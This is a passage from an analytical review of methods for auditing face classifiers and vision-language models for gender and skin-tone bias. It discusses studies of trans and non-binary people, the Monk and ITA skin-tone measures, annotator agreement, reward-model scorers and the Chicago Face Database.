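With 350 photographs per group, the gap between #man and #transman is too large to be due to chance. But the figures may not apply to trans men in general. Trans men who have just started hormone treatment may use #transman more often than those whom strangers always take for men, in which case the set contains too many people whom a classifier is likely to get wrong. Some trans men also use #man, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The groups may also differ in age, hair or makeup, which could affect the gap.

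Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the companies' training data contained few trans people, or only those with a conventional appearance. This is plausible, but they had no access to the data. A simpler explanation for part of the difference between services is that Amazon and Clarifai may differ mostly in their threshold for choosing between "female" and "male". Amazon did much better on trans women than on trans men, while Clarifai did about equally well on both. But across the 700 photographs in the two trans groups, their totals were almost the same, with 533 correct for Amazon and 537 for Clarifai. Amazon also leaned towards "female" for #man and #woman, while Clarifai leaned towards "male". Changing a service's threshold would improve its results for one trans group and worsen them for the other.

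The paper gives an accuracy of 0% for the 1,050 photographs tagged #nonbinary, #genderqueer or #agender. None of the answers available to the services was correct for these photographs, so the 0% doesn't measure their performance. The individual answers are more informative. One genderqueer user had written in capitals that this was a non-binary zone and that nobody should use "she", but every service classified the person as female. Amazon classified an agender person in a "not cis" T-shirt as female, while the other three services classified the person as male. The share of faces on which the services disagreed would have been a real measurement that auditors could compare across all seven hashtags.

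Like the figures for the parliamentary portraits, these describe classifiers as they were when tested. Scheuerman and colleagues destroyed the pictures to protect the people in them, so nobody can run the same test on a current model. Researchers still rely on the results; *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) takes its accuracy figures for trans people from the 2019 table. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) tested Amazon's and Clarifai's gender classifiers again, but on a different population, and found generally worse results for people with Down syndrome than for a control group.

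### The case against automatic gender labels

Keyes argues that nobody should build gender classifiers, starting from a review of 58 papers on automatic gender recognition published between 1995 and 2017. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having two categories, 72.4% treated it as unchangeable and 60.3% treated it as based on the body. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they suspected a picture labelled "female" showed "a man in a wig", and didn't mention that the person might be trans.

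Keyes thinks the objection would still apply if the training data were more varied. Being trans means that a person's own knowledge of their gender takes priority over what others assigned. A classifier assigns a gender without asking the person, however many trans people its training data includes. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive classifier "a contradiction in terms".

The practical harms depend on how a classifier is used. Some of the papers proposed classifiers for toilets and changing rooms that would alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender entered, which could expose trans people to questioning, police or violence. Others proposed billboards that show dresses to women and cars to men, so a trans man might see the advertisement change to dresses as he approached. Keyes recommends asking people for their gender, relying on what they have already disclosed, or measuring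 whatever gender was meant to stand in for. As an example of the last option, Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that a cosmetics company could look for makeup in pictures, which would also find men who wear it.

Auditors who use perceived labels reply that they make no claim about identity. Balakrishnan and colleagues define the gender of a face as what a casual observer would report about its appearance. Girrbach and colleagues argue that models have learned stereotypes about how groups look, and that researchers can't trace these to the training data without labels for appearance. Treatment often depends on appearance, so perceived labels suit the salary question. A model that gives lower salary estimates for women will also give a lower estimate for a trans man whose photograph it classifies as a woman's.

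This is a good defence of labels that researchers use only to compute averages, and Girrbach and colleagues release theirs only on request and only for research. It doesn't justify using gender labels to control who can enter a toilet, where each mistake affects a particular person. It also doesn't address discrimination that binary labels can hide. If a model writes hostile descriptions of people because they look trans, an audit that sorts everyone into "male" and "female" will spread those descriptions over both groups and may find no gap.

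The two sides disagree less about audits than about classifiers. Keyes asked for an audit of leading systems on pictures of trans people, including trans people of colour. Scheuerman and colleagues carried out much of it a year later, though they did not break the results down by race. They didn't need automatic labels because the people in the pictures had supplied their own. FHIBE, a newer set of photographs taken for audits, also records people's self-reported pronouns.

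### Non-binary people in audit sets

Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in their web pictures without a non-binary category, and they give two reasons. First, a photograph shows gender expression, not identity. To label someone non-binary, a viewer would have to interpret clothes or hair that mix or defy conventions, and that interpretation depends on the viewer's culture. Second, labellers hardly ever use the category. Human annotators chose it for less than 1% of people in the photograph collection FACET. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that a vision-language model with "nonbinary" among its options used it for 332 of 5,675,715 people in generated pictures, or about one in 17,000.

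The second reason is weaker than the first, because labellers who rarely use a category may not know what to look for. The first reason, taken strictly, also applies to men and women, since a photograph doesn't show that somebody identifies as a man. But most viewers share an idea of what a man looks like, so they can agree on the label "perceived as a man". They have no comparable shared idea of how a non-binary person looks.

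The photographs still include non-binary people, mostly labelled "male" or "female". Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that their categories contribute to erasing non-binary people. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats non-binary people needs their self-reports and a task that the model can answer correctly for them. Asking it to guess salaries or write descriptions would work, but asking it to choose between "male" and "female" would only reproduce the 0% result from the hashtag study.

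### Lipstick and neckties

Even the labels "male" and "female" may depend heavily on styling. Each of CelebA's 202,599 celebrity photographs has a yes-or-no label called "Male". Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, found that this label correlates with the labels for lipstick (−0.789), heavy makeup (−0.667) and neckties (0.330). The lipstick label alone accounts for about 62% of the variation in the gender label (0.789² ≈ 0.62).

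The correlation between lipstick and gender labels in CelebA could arise because most women in celebrity photographs wear lipstick, or because annotators treated lipstick as a sign that the person was a woman. CelebA's documentation has little information about who assigned the labels or how they settled doubtful cases, so it is hard to separate the two explanations. Either way, a classifier can score well on CelebA by detecting lipstick. One of the two classifiers in the grid study was trained on CelebA, and makeup was among the features that affected its errors.

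In some of the hashtag photographs, styling seems to have decided the result. Microsoft's image-labelling software, which is separate from its gender classifier, labelled a trans man with long wavy hair, eyeliner and red lipstick "woman". But it also labelled a blonde trans woman in fuchsia lipstick "boy", so lipstick can't have been the only cue.

### Agreement after the hard cases have gone

Near-perfect agreement about the gender of generated faces is weak evidence that the labels are sound. Researchers who prompt an image generator for "a female doctor" want a picture that viewers will recognise as a woman, and they often discard the pictures that fail. If two labellers then agree on every face, they have mainly confirmed that the generator followed the prompt. They may still disagree about photographs of women with short hair or men with makeup.

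Some labelling procedures explicitly remove the hard cases. *Beyond Content* (2025) used three vision-language models to sort generated pictures into "male", "female" and "neither". It also counted a picture as "neither" when no two models agreed, and left that category out of its percentages. It reports almost 100% agreement for pictures with a two-model consensus, but that figure doesn't measure how clear the gender was in the rest.

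Real photographs can have the same problem. Girrbach and colleagues trained and tested their classifier mostly on pictures that three other models had given the same gender label. It scored 97.2% on their test pictures, 95% on Phase (which other researchers had labelled) and 90% on FACET. They attribute the lower FACET score to mistakes in its labels, and they did find some odd ones, but a larger share of hard cases would also lower the score.

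### What dropping ambiguous faces does to a result

Balakrishnan and colleagues removed every face with an average gender rating between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 so that they could study clearly perceived men and women. This is reasonable for that purpose, but the results apply only to people with a gender-typical appearance.

Removing the middle of the scale can make a difference in error rates disappear. Suppose a classifier misjudges 2% of women whom viewers clearly see as women and 40% of women with ambiguous faces. In one group of women 5% have ambiguous faces, and in another 20% do, perhaps because short hair is more common there. The error rates are

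$$\text{first group: } 0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 3.9\%$$

$$\text{second group: } 0.80 \times 2\% + 0.20 \times 40\% = 9.6\%$$

Without the ambiguous faces, both error rates are 2%. The auditor would report that the classifier works equally well for both groups, although it misjudges more than twice as many women in the second group as in the first.

Dropping ambiguous faces can widen the measured gap in how a model treats men and women. Suppose a model guesses $80,000 for people who clearly look like men, $60,000 for people who clearly look like women and $70,000 for those in between. If a fifth of the men and a fifth of the women have ambiguous faces, the average guesses are $78,000 and $62,000, a gap of $16,000. Without the ambiguous faces, the gap is $20,000.

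Models may also behave differently when gender is unclear. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested four small open models on generated pictures of faceless or obscured figures at work, with 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations. When gender was clearly visible, the models reported it accurately. Three of the four almost never mentioned gender when asked what an obscured figure was doing. All four usually chose "male" when asked to guess "male" or "female", even for some jobs that mostly women do. In the United States 92% of hairdressers are women, but the models called between 88% and 97% of the obscured hairdressers male. Nurses were an exception, as the models called between 33% and 58% of them male.

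An audit with only clear faces would have missed this default to "male". Its exact size is uncertain, because one person checked the pictures for visible signs of gender, and the image generator may have given the figures slightly masculine bodies that this person did not notice. A model that defaults to "male" for an obscured figure may not do so for an androgynous face, because the obscured figure offers few gender cues, whereas the androgynous face offers conflicting ones.

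Auditors can avoid dropping faces altogether by keeping the viewers' average rating for each face and plotting the model's output against it. They can also treat ambiguous faces as a separate group, as the FOCUS team did in its small pilot with androgynous versions. If they do drop faces, they should report how many they removed from each group. In the example with two groups of women, readers would then have seen that the equal error rates excluded 5% of the faces in one group and 20% in the other.

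## Skin tone in place of race, and a test in which synthetic and real faces disagreed

Some auditors record how light or dark a person's skin is instead of deciding who looks Black or Latino. Buolamwini and Gebru did this with the parliamentary portraits, and many researchers have followed them. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) summarizes the reasoning: societies draw the boundaries between races differently, and much of what makes up race isn't visible in a picture, whereas skin colour is. *AI-Face* (Lin, Santosh and colleagues, 2024), a large collection of real and generated faces, uses skin tone partly because an African and an African American may look alike but belong to different racial categories. Skin tone is also useful when race labels are missing or privacy law restricts them.

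Skin tone covers only part of what people see as race, and it is harder to measure than it sounds. It leaves out hair texture and facial features, which is one reason Abdel Magid and colleagues decided against using it in their audit of reward models.

### A sunburn scale, ten swatches and an angle

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale to predict how patients' skin would react to ultraviolet light. Type I skin always burns and never tans, and type VI never burns. The scale began with four types for white patients, and Fitzpatrick later added two for darker skin. Doctors assign a type partly by asking about past sunburns, which an auditor can't do with a photograph. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), people with darker skin in particular find the scale less inclusive than the alternatives.

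The best-known alternative is the Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk designed and Google released in 2022. It has ten colour swatches from very pale to very dark, and annotators choose the one closest to the person's skin. Ten is a compromise, because an older chart with 36 shades may be too fine for annotators to use consistently (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023, *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*).

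Auditors can also calculate skin tone from the pixels. They first convert the colours to CIELAB, a system designed to match human colour perception. In CIELAB, $L^*$ is lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), $a^*$ runs from green to red, and $b^*$ runs from blue to yellow. The individual typology angle is

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

and a higher angle means lighter skin. Skin with a lightness of 60 and a $b^*$ of 20 has an ITA of arctan(0.5) × 180/π, or 26.6°. A common rule counts everything above 28° as light (Fitzpatrick types I to III) and everything else as dark, so this person counts as dark. If the photograph were slightly brighter and $L^*$ were 61, the ITA would be 28.8° and the same person would count as light.

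The formula also mixes lightness with yellowness. Two people with a lightness of 40 are equally dark, but if one has a yellowness ($b^*$) of 10 and the other 20, their angles are −45° and −26.6°, so the person with yellower skin gets a lighter score. Above a lightness of 50, yellower skin gets a darker score. The formula leaves out redness, as its inventors acknowledged when they proposed it for white skin.

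### Agreement to within one step

Skin tone labels need the same checks as race labels, but researchers often skip them. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the labelling in detail, analysed its uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone. Four used racial terms, including "Asian-skin", as skin tone categories, which defeats the purpose of using skin tone instead of race.

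They then ran an experiment in which 165 annotators in the United States marked the lightest and darkest plausible tone for a picture on a sliding scale, with either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk colours shown below it. Half of the conditions used portraits, and half used medical photographs of skin conditions with no complete face. Annotators agreed more about the portraits than about the medical photographs, but the choice between Fitzpatrick and Monk made no significant difference to agreement. Annotators generally marked narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light.

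Annotators may have agreed more on portraits because, as Barrett and colleagues suggest, a face lets them infer the person's race and use it to judge the skin. If so, the portrait labels contain some of the racial judgement that skin tone was supposed to replace. The experiment can't confirm this, because a patch of diseased skin is harder to judge for other reasons, and the comparison used only 12 portraits and 11 medical photographs. Showing annotators healthy skin cropped from the same portraits would be a fairer comparison.

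Schumann and colleagues were more optimistic. They photographed 19 people who together cover the whole Monk scale, in different lighting and poses, and released the 1,515 pictures as a training set for annotators. Monk supplied the reference labels. Annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, five per country, then labelled every picture. For 18 of the 19 people photographed, the median label was within one step of Monk's.

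Annotators in different regions labeled people differently, though. In a smaller test with professional photographers, those in India tended to place one person between 3 and 5 on the Monk scale, while those in the United States chose 5 to 7. For difficult pictures, the researchers recommend at least ten ratings, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

Agreement on the exact tone is much lower. For *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label 1,000 people on the Monk scale. Pairs of annotators chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time, but were within one step of each other 88% of the time. The same labels had an intraclass correlation of 0.939, which the researchers call excellent.

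These figures don't contradict each other. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in labels that comes from real differences between the people pictured:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{variance of annotators' errors}}$$

Suppose annotators' errors have a variance of 1, so they are typically off by about one step. If the set has equal numbers of people at all ten tones, the variance between people is 8.25 and the correlation is 8.25 / 9.25, or 0.89. If everyone is at Monk 4, 5 or 6, the variance between people falls to 0.67 and the correlation to 0.67 / 1.67, or 0.40, even though the annotators are just as accurate. Matias and colleagues chose 100 people from each tone for this check, which favours a high correlation. Schumann and colleagues also found correlations of at least 0.875 on ordinary web photographs,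 where light skin was much more common, so the range of tones isn't the only reason for high figures. Still, an auditor can safely compare Monk 2 with Monk 9, but a difference between Monk 5 and Monk 6 mostly reflects annotators' errors.

### The same face under another lamp

Matias and colleagues warn that a person at Monk 10, the darkest tone, may look like Monk 3 in intense light. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* also cites controlled experiments in which the lighting, camera or background shifted the apparent tone by more than one Monk step.

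People can partly correct for this because they also see the rest of the scene. Schumann and colleagues found that the median label was on average 0.78 steps from Monk's, in good light and bad. Software that only matches colours does much worse. Matias and colleagues tested an existing tool of this kind on their photographs, and its result matched the annotators' tone 12% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing. A neural network that they trained on whole pictures matched the annotators' tone 43% of the time and came within one step 87% of the time. One annotator labelled most of these people, so the network may have learned that annotator's habits along with skin tone.

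A more direct solution is to measure the skin itself. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) measured volunteers' faces and hands with a calibrated hand-held sensor, then checked annotators' ratings against the sensor's readings. The method works for volunteers in a studio but not for photographs from the web.

Controlled lighting doesn't guarantee agreement on skin tone. In *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026), software matched 45 people to the Monk scale from pictures taken in even, frontal light, and its answers often differed from the people's own. The paper attributes the differences partly to human perception, but also notes that the scale's reference colours come from uncalibrated lighting, so the software may have been matching skin to imprecise colours.

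Whether lighting counts as an error depends on what the audit tests. Apparent colour is the right thing to measure if the audit tests whether a model responds to dark pixels on a face, since the model receives nothing else. But if it tests whether the model treats dark-skinned people worse, a pale man photographed in dim light doesn't belong in the dark-skinned group.

### Adding red and yellow

William Thong, Przemyslaw Joniak and Alice Xiang argue in *Beyond Skin Tone* that light and dark are not enough. They propose measuring lightness together with the hue angle:

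$$h^* = \arctan\left(\frac{b^*}{a^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

Skin with equal amounts of red and yellow has a hue angle of 45°, and yellower skin has a higher one. Skin counts as yellow if its hue angle is above 55° and red if it is below, and as light if its lightness is above 60. This scheme uses lightness instead of ITA because ITA and hue both depend on $b^*$, so they would be correlated.

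Measuring hue revealed gaps that a light-to-dark scale would miss. In FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 faces often used to train image generators, 53% of the faces had light, red skin, and fewer than 5% had dark, yellow skin. When Thong and colleagues tested Twitter's cropping software on pictures with two faces, it chose lighter skin more often than darker skin, and redder skin more often than yellower skin by almost as much.

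They also changed the hue of celebrity faces while keeping the lightness constant. Making the skin redder barely affected gender classification, but it led Amazon's and Microsoft's software to detect more smiles. Microsoft's accuracy on unsmiling faces fell from 80.8% to 69.8%, and Amazon's from 93.7% to 86.4%. The software may be responding to colour, but the researchers edited the faces with an image generator and acknowledge that such edits can change other features, such as the direction of the eyes. If reddening a face also lifted the corners of the mouth slightly, some of the software's new answers would be correct. People could check this by rating the edited faces for smiling.

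Hue is still in use. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) describes both ITA and hue as ways to treat skin colour as a continuous quantity instead of sorting people into types. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) also analyses hue, but reports skin colour alongside race labels, not in place of them. Reporting both seems better, because two groups can have the same skin tone and still be treated differently. Hue doesn't solve the lighting problem either, since a warm lamp makes any face redder.

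### How GRAS labels skin tone

GRAS, the benchmark from *Ask Me Again Differently*, consists of yes-or-no questions about 100 personality traits, half of them favourable ("honest") and half unfavourable ("cruel"). Malik, Abdullah and colleagues worded each question five ways and recorded the probability that a vision-language model answered "Yes".

For race, gender and age, GRAS uses photographs from FairFace. For skin tone, it uses 1,440 real faces from AI-Face, with equal numbers at each Monk tone. Software assigned these tones. It locates the face, excludes the eyes and mouth, and sorts the remaining pixels into three groups of similar colour. It then matches the largest group to the Monk swatch with the closest red, green and blue values. The software does not correct for lighting. Lin and colleagues had people check the gender and age labels in AI-Face, but not the skin tones.

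There is some reason to doubt AI-Face's skin tone labels. Fewer than 1% of its faces are labeled Monk 1 to 3, and 66% are labeled Monk 5 or 6. The mix of generated faces in the collection may explain some of this, but the software may also label light skin too dark, because skin in ordinary photographs is seldom as bright as a pale swatch.

The table shows results for three of the ten tones and, for comparison, for the Black people in the FairFace photographs. The first number in each cell is the percentage of favourable traits for which the group's average "Yes" probability was above the overall average. The second is the corresponding percentage for unfavourable traits.

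| Model | Monk 1 | Monk 5 | Monk 9 | Black people in FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 12 / 22 | 66 / 2 | 28 / 98 | 86 / 26 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 4 / 58 | 92 / 0 | 2 / 100 | 44 / 98 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 16 / 6 | 88 / 0 | 14 / 100 | 68 / 46 |
| Phi-4 | 2 / 44 | 92 / 0 | 4 / 100 | 38 / 66 |
| BLIP-2 | 2 / 0 | 100 / 8 | 0 / 90 | 24 / 84 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that the models attribute negative traits to darker skin and positive traits to lighter skin. The result for Monk 9 is consistent with this, but a simple preference for lighter skin would not explain why people at Monk 1, the lightest tone, did far worse on favourable traits than those at Monk 5. PaliGemma 2 also associated Black people in FairFace with most of the favourable traits and few of the unfavourable ones, almost the reverse of its answers for Monk 9.

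Lighting could explain both oddities. If many Monk 1 pictures are overexposed and many Monk 9 pictures are underexposed, the models may be responding to poor photographs at both ends of the scale. Other explanations are possible. The researchers note that some combinations of age and gender are rare at Monk 1 to 3, and the two sets of photographs may differ in smiling, age or picture quality. People could label the 1,440 faces to show how many are at the wrong tone, and a comparison of background brightness would show whether the darkest group was photographed in dimmer light.

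The benchmark's summary score adds little. For each attribute, such as skin tone, it takes the percentage of traits with a statistically significant difference between groups in at least one of the five wordings, then averages the percentages over the four attributes. All five models scored between 98 and 100. Malik and colleagues describe 0 as the unbiased ideal, but with five tests at the usual 5% threshold, an unbiased model would score between 5 and 23 by chance, depending on how similar its answers to the five wordings were. The models are far above that range, but the score doesn't distinguish large differences from small ones, and it counts differences due to lighting or smiles the same as those due to skin.

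### Seven versions of one face

An auditor can avoid labelling people's skin tone by editing it and comparing versions of the same face. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Mingyang Xu did this to test four models that score the quality of pictures: PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and LAION-Aesthetics. Developers have used LAION-Aesthetics to choose training pictures for Stable Diffusion. If it gives lower scores to pictures of dark-skinned people, fewer of those pictures will appear in the training data.

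Xu started with 210 photographs of real faces from FairFace, 30 for each of its seven racial groups, and 54 pictures of faces generated by Stable Diffusion XL. Xu used software to find the skin in each picture and shifted its lightness by −15, −10, −5, 0, +5, +10 or +15 units of $L^*$, blending the edges and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. This produced seven versions of each picture, for a total of 1,470 pictures of real faces and 378 of generated ones.

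The simplest analysis, a straight line fitted through the seven scores, can mislead. Suppose a photograph scores 5.50 as taken, 5.40 after the largest darkening and 5.42 after the largest lightening. The scores form an inverted U with the original at the top, but the fitted line is almost flat, so an auditor could conclude that lightness hardly matters even though both changes lower the score. If the auditor had tested only lighter versions, the line would slope down and could be mistaken for evidence of a preference for dark skin.

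Xu therefore reports a fidelity index, which measures how much a picture's score drops when its skin tone is changed in either direction, and an asymmetry, which measures whether lightening or darkening lowers the score more. A negative asymmetry means that the scorer favours darker skin. To measure the practical effect, Xu also has the scorer choose the best of four candidates and reports how far the chosen skin tone differs, in degrees of ITA, from that of a random choice.

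| Scorer | Asymmetry, generated | Asymmetry, real | Shift in chosen tone, generated | Shift in chosen tone, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −0.211 | +0.032 | −26.1° | +0.2° (n.s.) |
| PickScore | −0.051 (n.s.) | −0.008 (n.s.) | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | +0.014 (n.s.) | +0.016 (n.s.) | −0.2° (n.s.) | −1.3° (n.s.) |

(Here "n.s." means not statistically significant.)

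On generated faces, the LAION scorer strongly favoured darker skin, and choosing the highest-scoring of four candidates made the skin much darker. On real faces, the scorer favoured lighter skin, but the asymmetry was only about a seventh as large, and choosing the highest-scoring candidate gave almost the same skin tone as choosing at random. The scores of the real faces formed the inverted U, with the unedited photograph near the top.

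### Changing everything except the skin

An inverted U could arise because a scorer marks down unnatural skin or because it marks down any edited picture. To separate these explanations, Xu ran a placebo test, applying the same lightness shifts to everything except the skin in the same 210 real photographs.

The LAION scorer's penalty for the placebo was 0.81 times its penalty for changing the skin, and PickScore's was 1.22 times. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1, so most of the penalty seems not to be specific to skin. But the ratios are imprecise, and LAION's true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.19, so part of its penalty might still be specific to skin.

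Xu interprets the penalty as a preference for fidelity, meaning closeness to the original picture. But lightening the skin alone or darkening the background alone also changes the contrast between them, so a scorer that penalizes unusual contrast would give both edits lower scores. Shifting the lightness of the whole picture by the same amount would help separate these explanations.

Other edits also show that "fidelity" is too general a name. Xu rotated the colours of the photographs and blurred them. The LAION scorer penalized both, and blurring lowered its scores about six times as much as changing the skin did. PickScore gave strongly blurred pictures higher scores than sharp ones. HPSv2 didn't penalize any of the four kinds of edit, and ImageReward clearly penalized only blurring. The fidelity explanation therefore fits the LAION scorer well and PickScore fairly well, but not the other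 two.

### How much the disagreement proves

Four scorers and three measurements give 12 comparisons between generated and real faces. The result reversed with both sides statistically significant in only four, three of which involve HPSv2. PickScore kept the same sign in two, and in the other six at least one side was not significant.

Xu discounts HPSv2's reversed scores because the numbers are tiny, but the four scorers don't use a common scale. A difference of 0.0027 may be large for a model whose scores are all close together. It evidently mattered here, because choosing the images HPSv2 scored highest made the skin 14.3° darker in the generated set and 4.3° lighter in the real one.

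PickScore's result may have transferred to the real faces better than it appears. One unit of lightness changed the ITA by an average of 3.35° in the generated faces but only 2.05° in the real ones. Dividing by these figures turns PickScore's shifts of −5.2° and −3.2° into −1.6 units of lightness in both sets. On this rough calculation, its preference for darker skin didn't shrink, and the apparent decrease comes from ITA being more sensitive to lightness in the generated faces. The LAION scorer's shift still nearly disappears after the conversion, going from −7.8 units in the generated faces to +0.1 in the real ones.

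The generated sample is also effectively smaller than 54 faces, because one image generator made them all by combining three scenes, three random starting points and six skin types. If that generator lights faces unusually brightly in those scenes, darkening the skin might improve nearly every picture. Photographs of 54 unrelated people would be much less likely to share such a quirk.

Xu attributes the disagreement to differences in composition and lighting that appear when the generator draws different skin tones. This can't be the whole explanation for the asymmetry, because each picture is compared only with edited versions of itself. The starting pictures matter more, since FairFace consists mostly of ordinary Flickr photographs, while the generated faces may be brighter, sharper or framed differently. The comparison of real with generated faces is observational, and the LAION scorer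 might also favour darker skin in professional portraits of real people. Repeating the test on real portraits that resemble the generated ones would show whether the generator is responsible.

The study also provides little evidence about race. Lightening a Black man's skin by 15 units doesn't change his hair or features, and few viewers would take him for a white man, so Xu doesn't claim to contradict the reward-model audit. Thirty photographs per racial group are also too few to rule out differences between groups. The LAION scorer's asymmetry seemed to differ between East Asian and Indian faces (p = 0.014), but with 21 pairs among the seven groups, about one would fall below 0.05 by chance. After correcting for this, Xu found differences between the groups only for HPSv2.

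Despite these limits, the result for the LAION scorer shows that a bias measured on generated faces needs to be checked on real ones before anyone applies the finding to people. An auditor who had only the generated faces would have reported a strong preference for dark skin, with a narrow margin of error, and the same edit on photographs of real people would not have supported it. One example can't show how often this happens. For the reward models that ranked white people highest, the check would mean editing the apparent race of people in real photographs, as the FOCUS team did, and scoring the results.

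## The Chicago Face Database and FHIBE: photographs taken for the purpose, with self-reported labels

Auditors can avoid image generators by photographing volunteers, who can also state their own race or gender. The Chicago Face Database and FHIBE (the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark) both use self-reported labels. The Chicago photographs keep nearly everything except the face constant, while FHIBE shows people at home, at work and outdoors across the world, and records many of the other differences between photographs.

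### A grey T-shirt and three lamps

Debbie Ma, Joshua Correll and Bernd Wittenbrink created the University of Chicago's *Chicago Face Database* for research on how people react to faces. The first version, released in 2014, had photographs of 158 people who identified as Black or white. A year later the researchers added 439 people, including Asian and Latino volunteers, for a total of 597.

For the original photographs, each volunteer wore a grey T-shirt and sat in front of a white cloth, at a fixed distance from a camera at eye level. Three lamps kept the lighting the same. The researchers then edited the pictures to remove earrings, piercings and facial hair, make the faces the same size and even out the colour temperature. This rules out several of the confounds in other sets, such as clothes that suggest a person's income and dim light that makes pale skin look dark.

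The volunteers still differ in hair, age, face shape, attractiveness and how typical they look of their group. To record such differences, 1,087 people rated the original faces. Most of them rated ten faces, and each face received about 74 sets of ratings. The raters guessed each person's age, race and gender, and scored traits such as attractiveness and trustworthiness from 1 to 7. The database therefore has both self-reported and perceived labels for the same faces.

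These attractiveness scores are suitable for comparisons within a group, but they don't work well for picking Black and white faces that are equally attractive. The researchers asked raters to compare each person with others of the same race and gender, so if a Black man and a white man both score 5, that means only that each is more attractive than most men of his own race. If raters generally preferred white faces, the scores would not show it. An auditor who wants to match faces across groups would need new ratings collected without that instruction.

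The average scores are very reliable (0.89 to 0.99), though the researchers warn that the number of raters inflates these figures. If the scores of two individual raters correlate at $r$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With 74 raters, the average ratings can reach a reliability of 0.89 even if individual raters' scores correlate at only 0.10. A second group of raters would probably produce similar averages, but any two raters may disagree widely about a face.

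The database also includes measurements of the nose, lips, chin and cheekbones, which nobody recorded for the synthetic grids. An auditor could use these measurements to check whether a classifier's errors depend on face shape.

The Chicago team asked 26 researchers how suitable each face was for a study needing, for example, pictures of Black women. The researchers preferred faces that looked typical of their race and gender, as well as attractive and trustworthy-looking ones. The team cautions that such preferences could inflate the effects that studies measure. An audit that used only the "suitable" faces would also exclude many of the same people as an audit that dropped ambiguous faces.

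The *Chicago Face Database* website now also offers photographs of 88 people with multiracial ancestry and 142 people from Delhi. Since April 2024, its terms have explicitly prohibited releasing the pictures to cloud-based services, such as AI image editing. An auditor would apparently need permission before using the pictures to test a model that runs only on a company's servers, such as GPT or Gemini.

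### From a model's numbers to its search results

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, used the Chicago photographs to study models that, like CLIP, convert pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. They wanted to know whether biases in those numbers carry over into search results. They chose this set over FairFace because the people in it had identified themselves and the pictures were cleaner. (Cleaner pictures are also easier, which may have helped the FairFace classifier reach 90% accuracy on them with merged groups.)

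For each picture $\mathbf{w}$, they compared its similarity to 25 very positive words, $A$, and 25 very negative ones, $B$:

$$\text{es}(\mathbf{w}, A, B) = \frac{\text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{a}) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{b})}{\text{std}_{x \in A \cup B}\cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{x})}$$

A face with an average similarity of 0.25 to the positive words and 0.24 to the negative ones scores 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.02. The model then retrieved the 500 closest sentences from a collection built on about 20,000 words, and the researchers averaged people's ratings of how pleasant those words are. They then correlated the two measures across 1,000 pictures of one group, such as Black women.

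The average correlation was 0.83 across 114 analyses, which covered three models, six groups and searches in both directions. High correlations are unsurprising, because both measures come from the same similarities. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link isn't automatic, since it was weaker for underrepresented groups. The result suggests that auditors can use a quick test of the model's numbers to predict much of what a search will return.

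A high correlation doesn't show that any group gets worse results. A model could retrieve equally pleasant words for Black and white women on average, and the correlation would still be high as long as individual faces differed. The study also covers fewer people than its 1,000 pictures per group suggest. The database has about 75 people for each combination of race and gender, so Ghate and colleagues expanded it by blending faces from the same group. Blending tends to average out unusual features, and a blended face has no self-reported label of its own.

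### Differences among women, and among Black people

A self-reported label puts all women in one group, however feminine they look. *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such differences in appearance affect vision-language models. The study used 40 neutral faces from RADIATE, another set of standardized photographs, with ten each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. 415 survey respondents rated how male or female and how Black or white the faces looked.

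For every person, GPT-4 Turbo, BLIP-3, Ovis1.6 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 50 short stories about a typical day in that person's life. The researchers converted the stories into lists of numbers to measure how similar the stories were. A model that writes nearly the same story about every woman but varied stories about men is stereotyping women, even if each story is harmless.

All four models wrote more uniform stories about women than about men. The more typical of their gender two people looked, the more similar the stories about them were. Three models wrote more uniform stories about white people than about Black people. Looking typical of one's race mattered only in Llama 3.2, where it went with more varied stories.

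That fits poorly with *Vision-Language Models Represent Darker-Skinned Black Individuals as More Homogeneous* (Lee and Jeon, 2024), since skin tone is part of what makes a face look typically Black. Twenty Black faces may cover too narrow a range to show the effect. Lee and colleagues also noticed that in three of the models, the stories became more varied at the extremes of racial typicality, which a straight-line analysis can miss.

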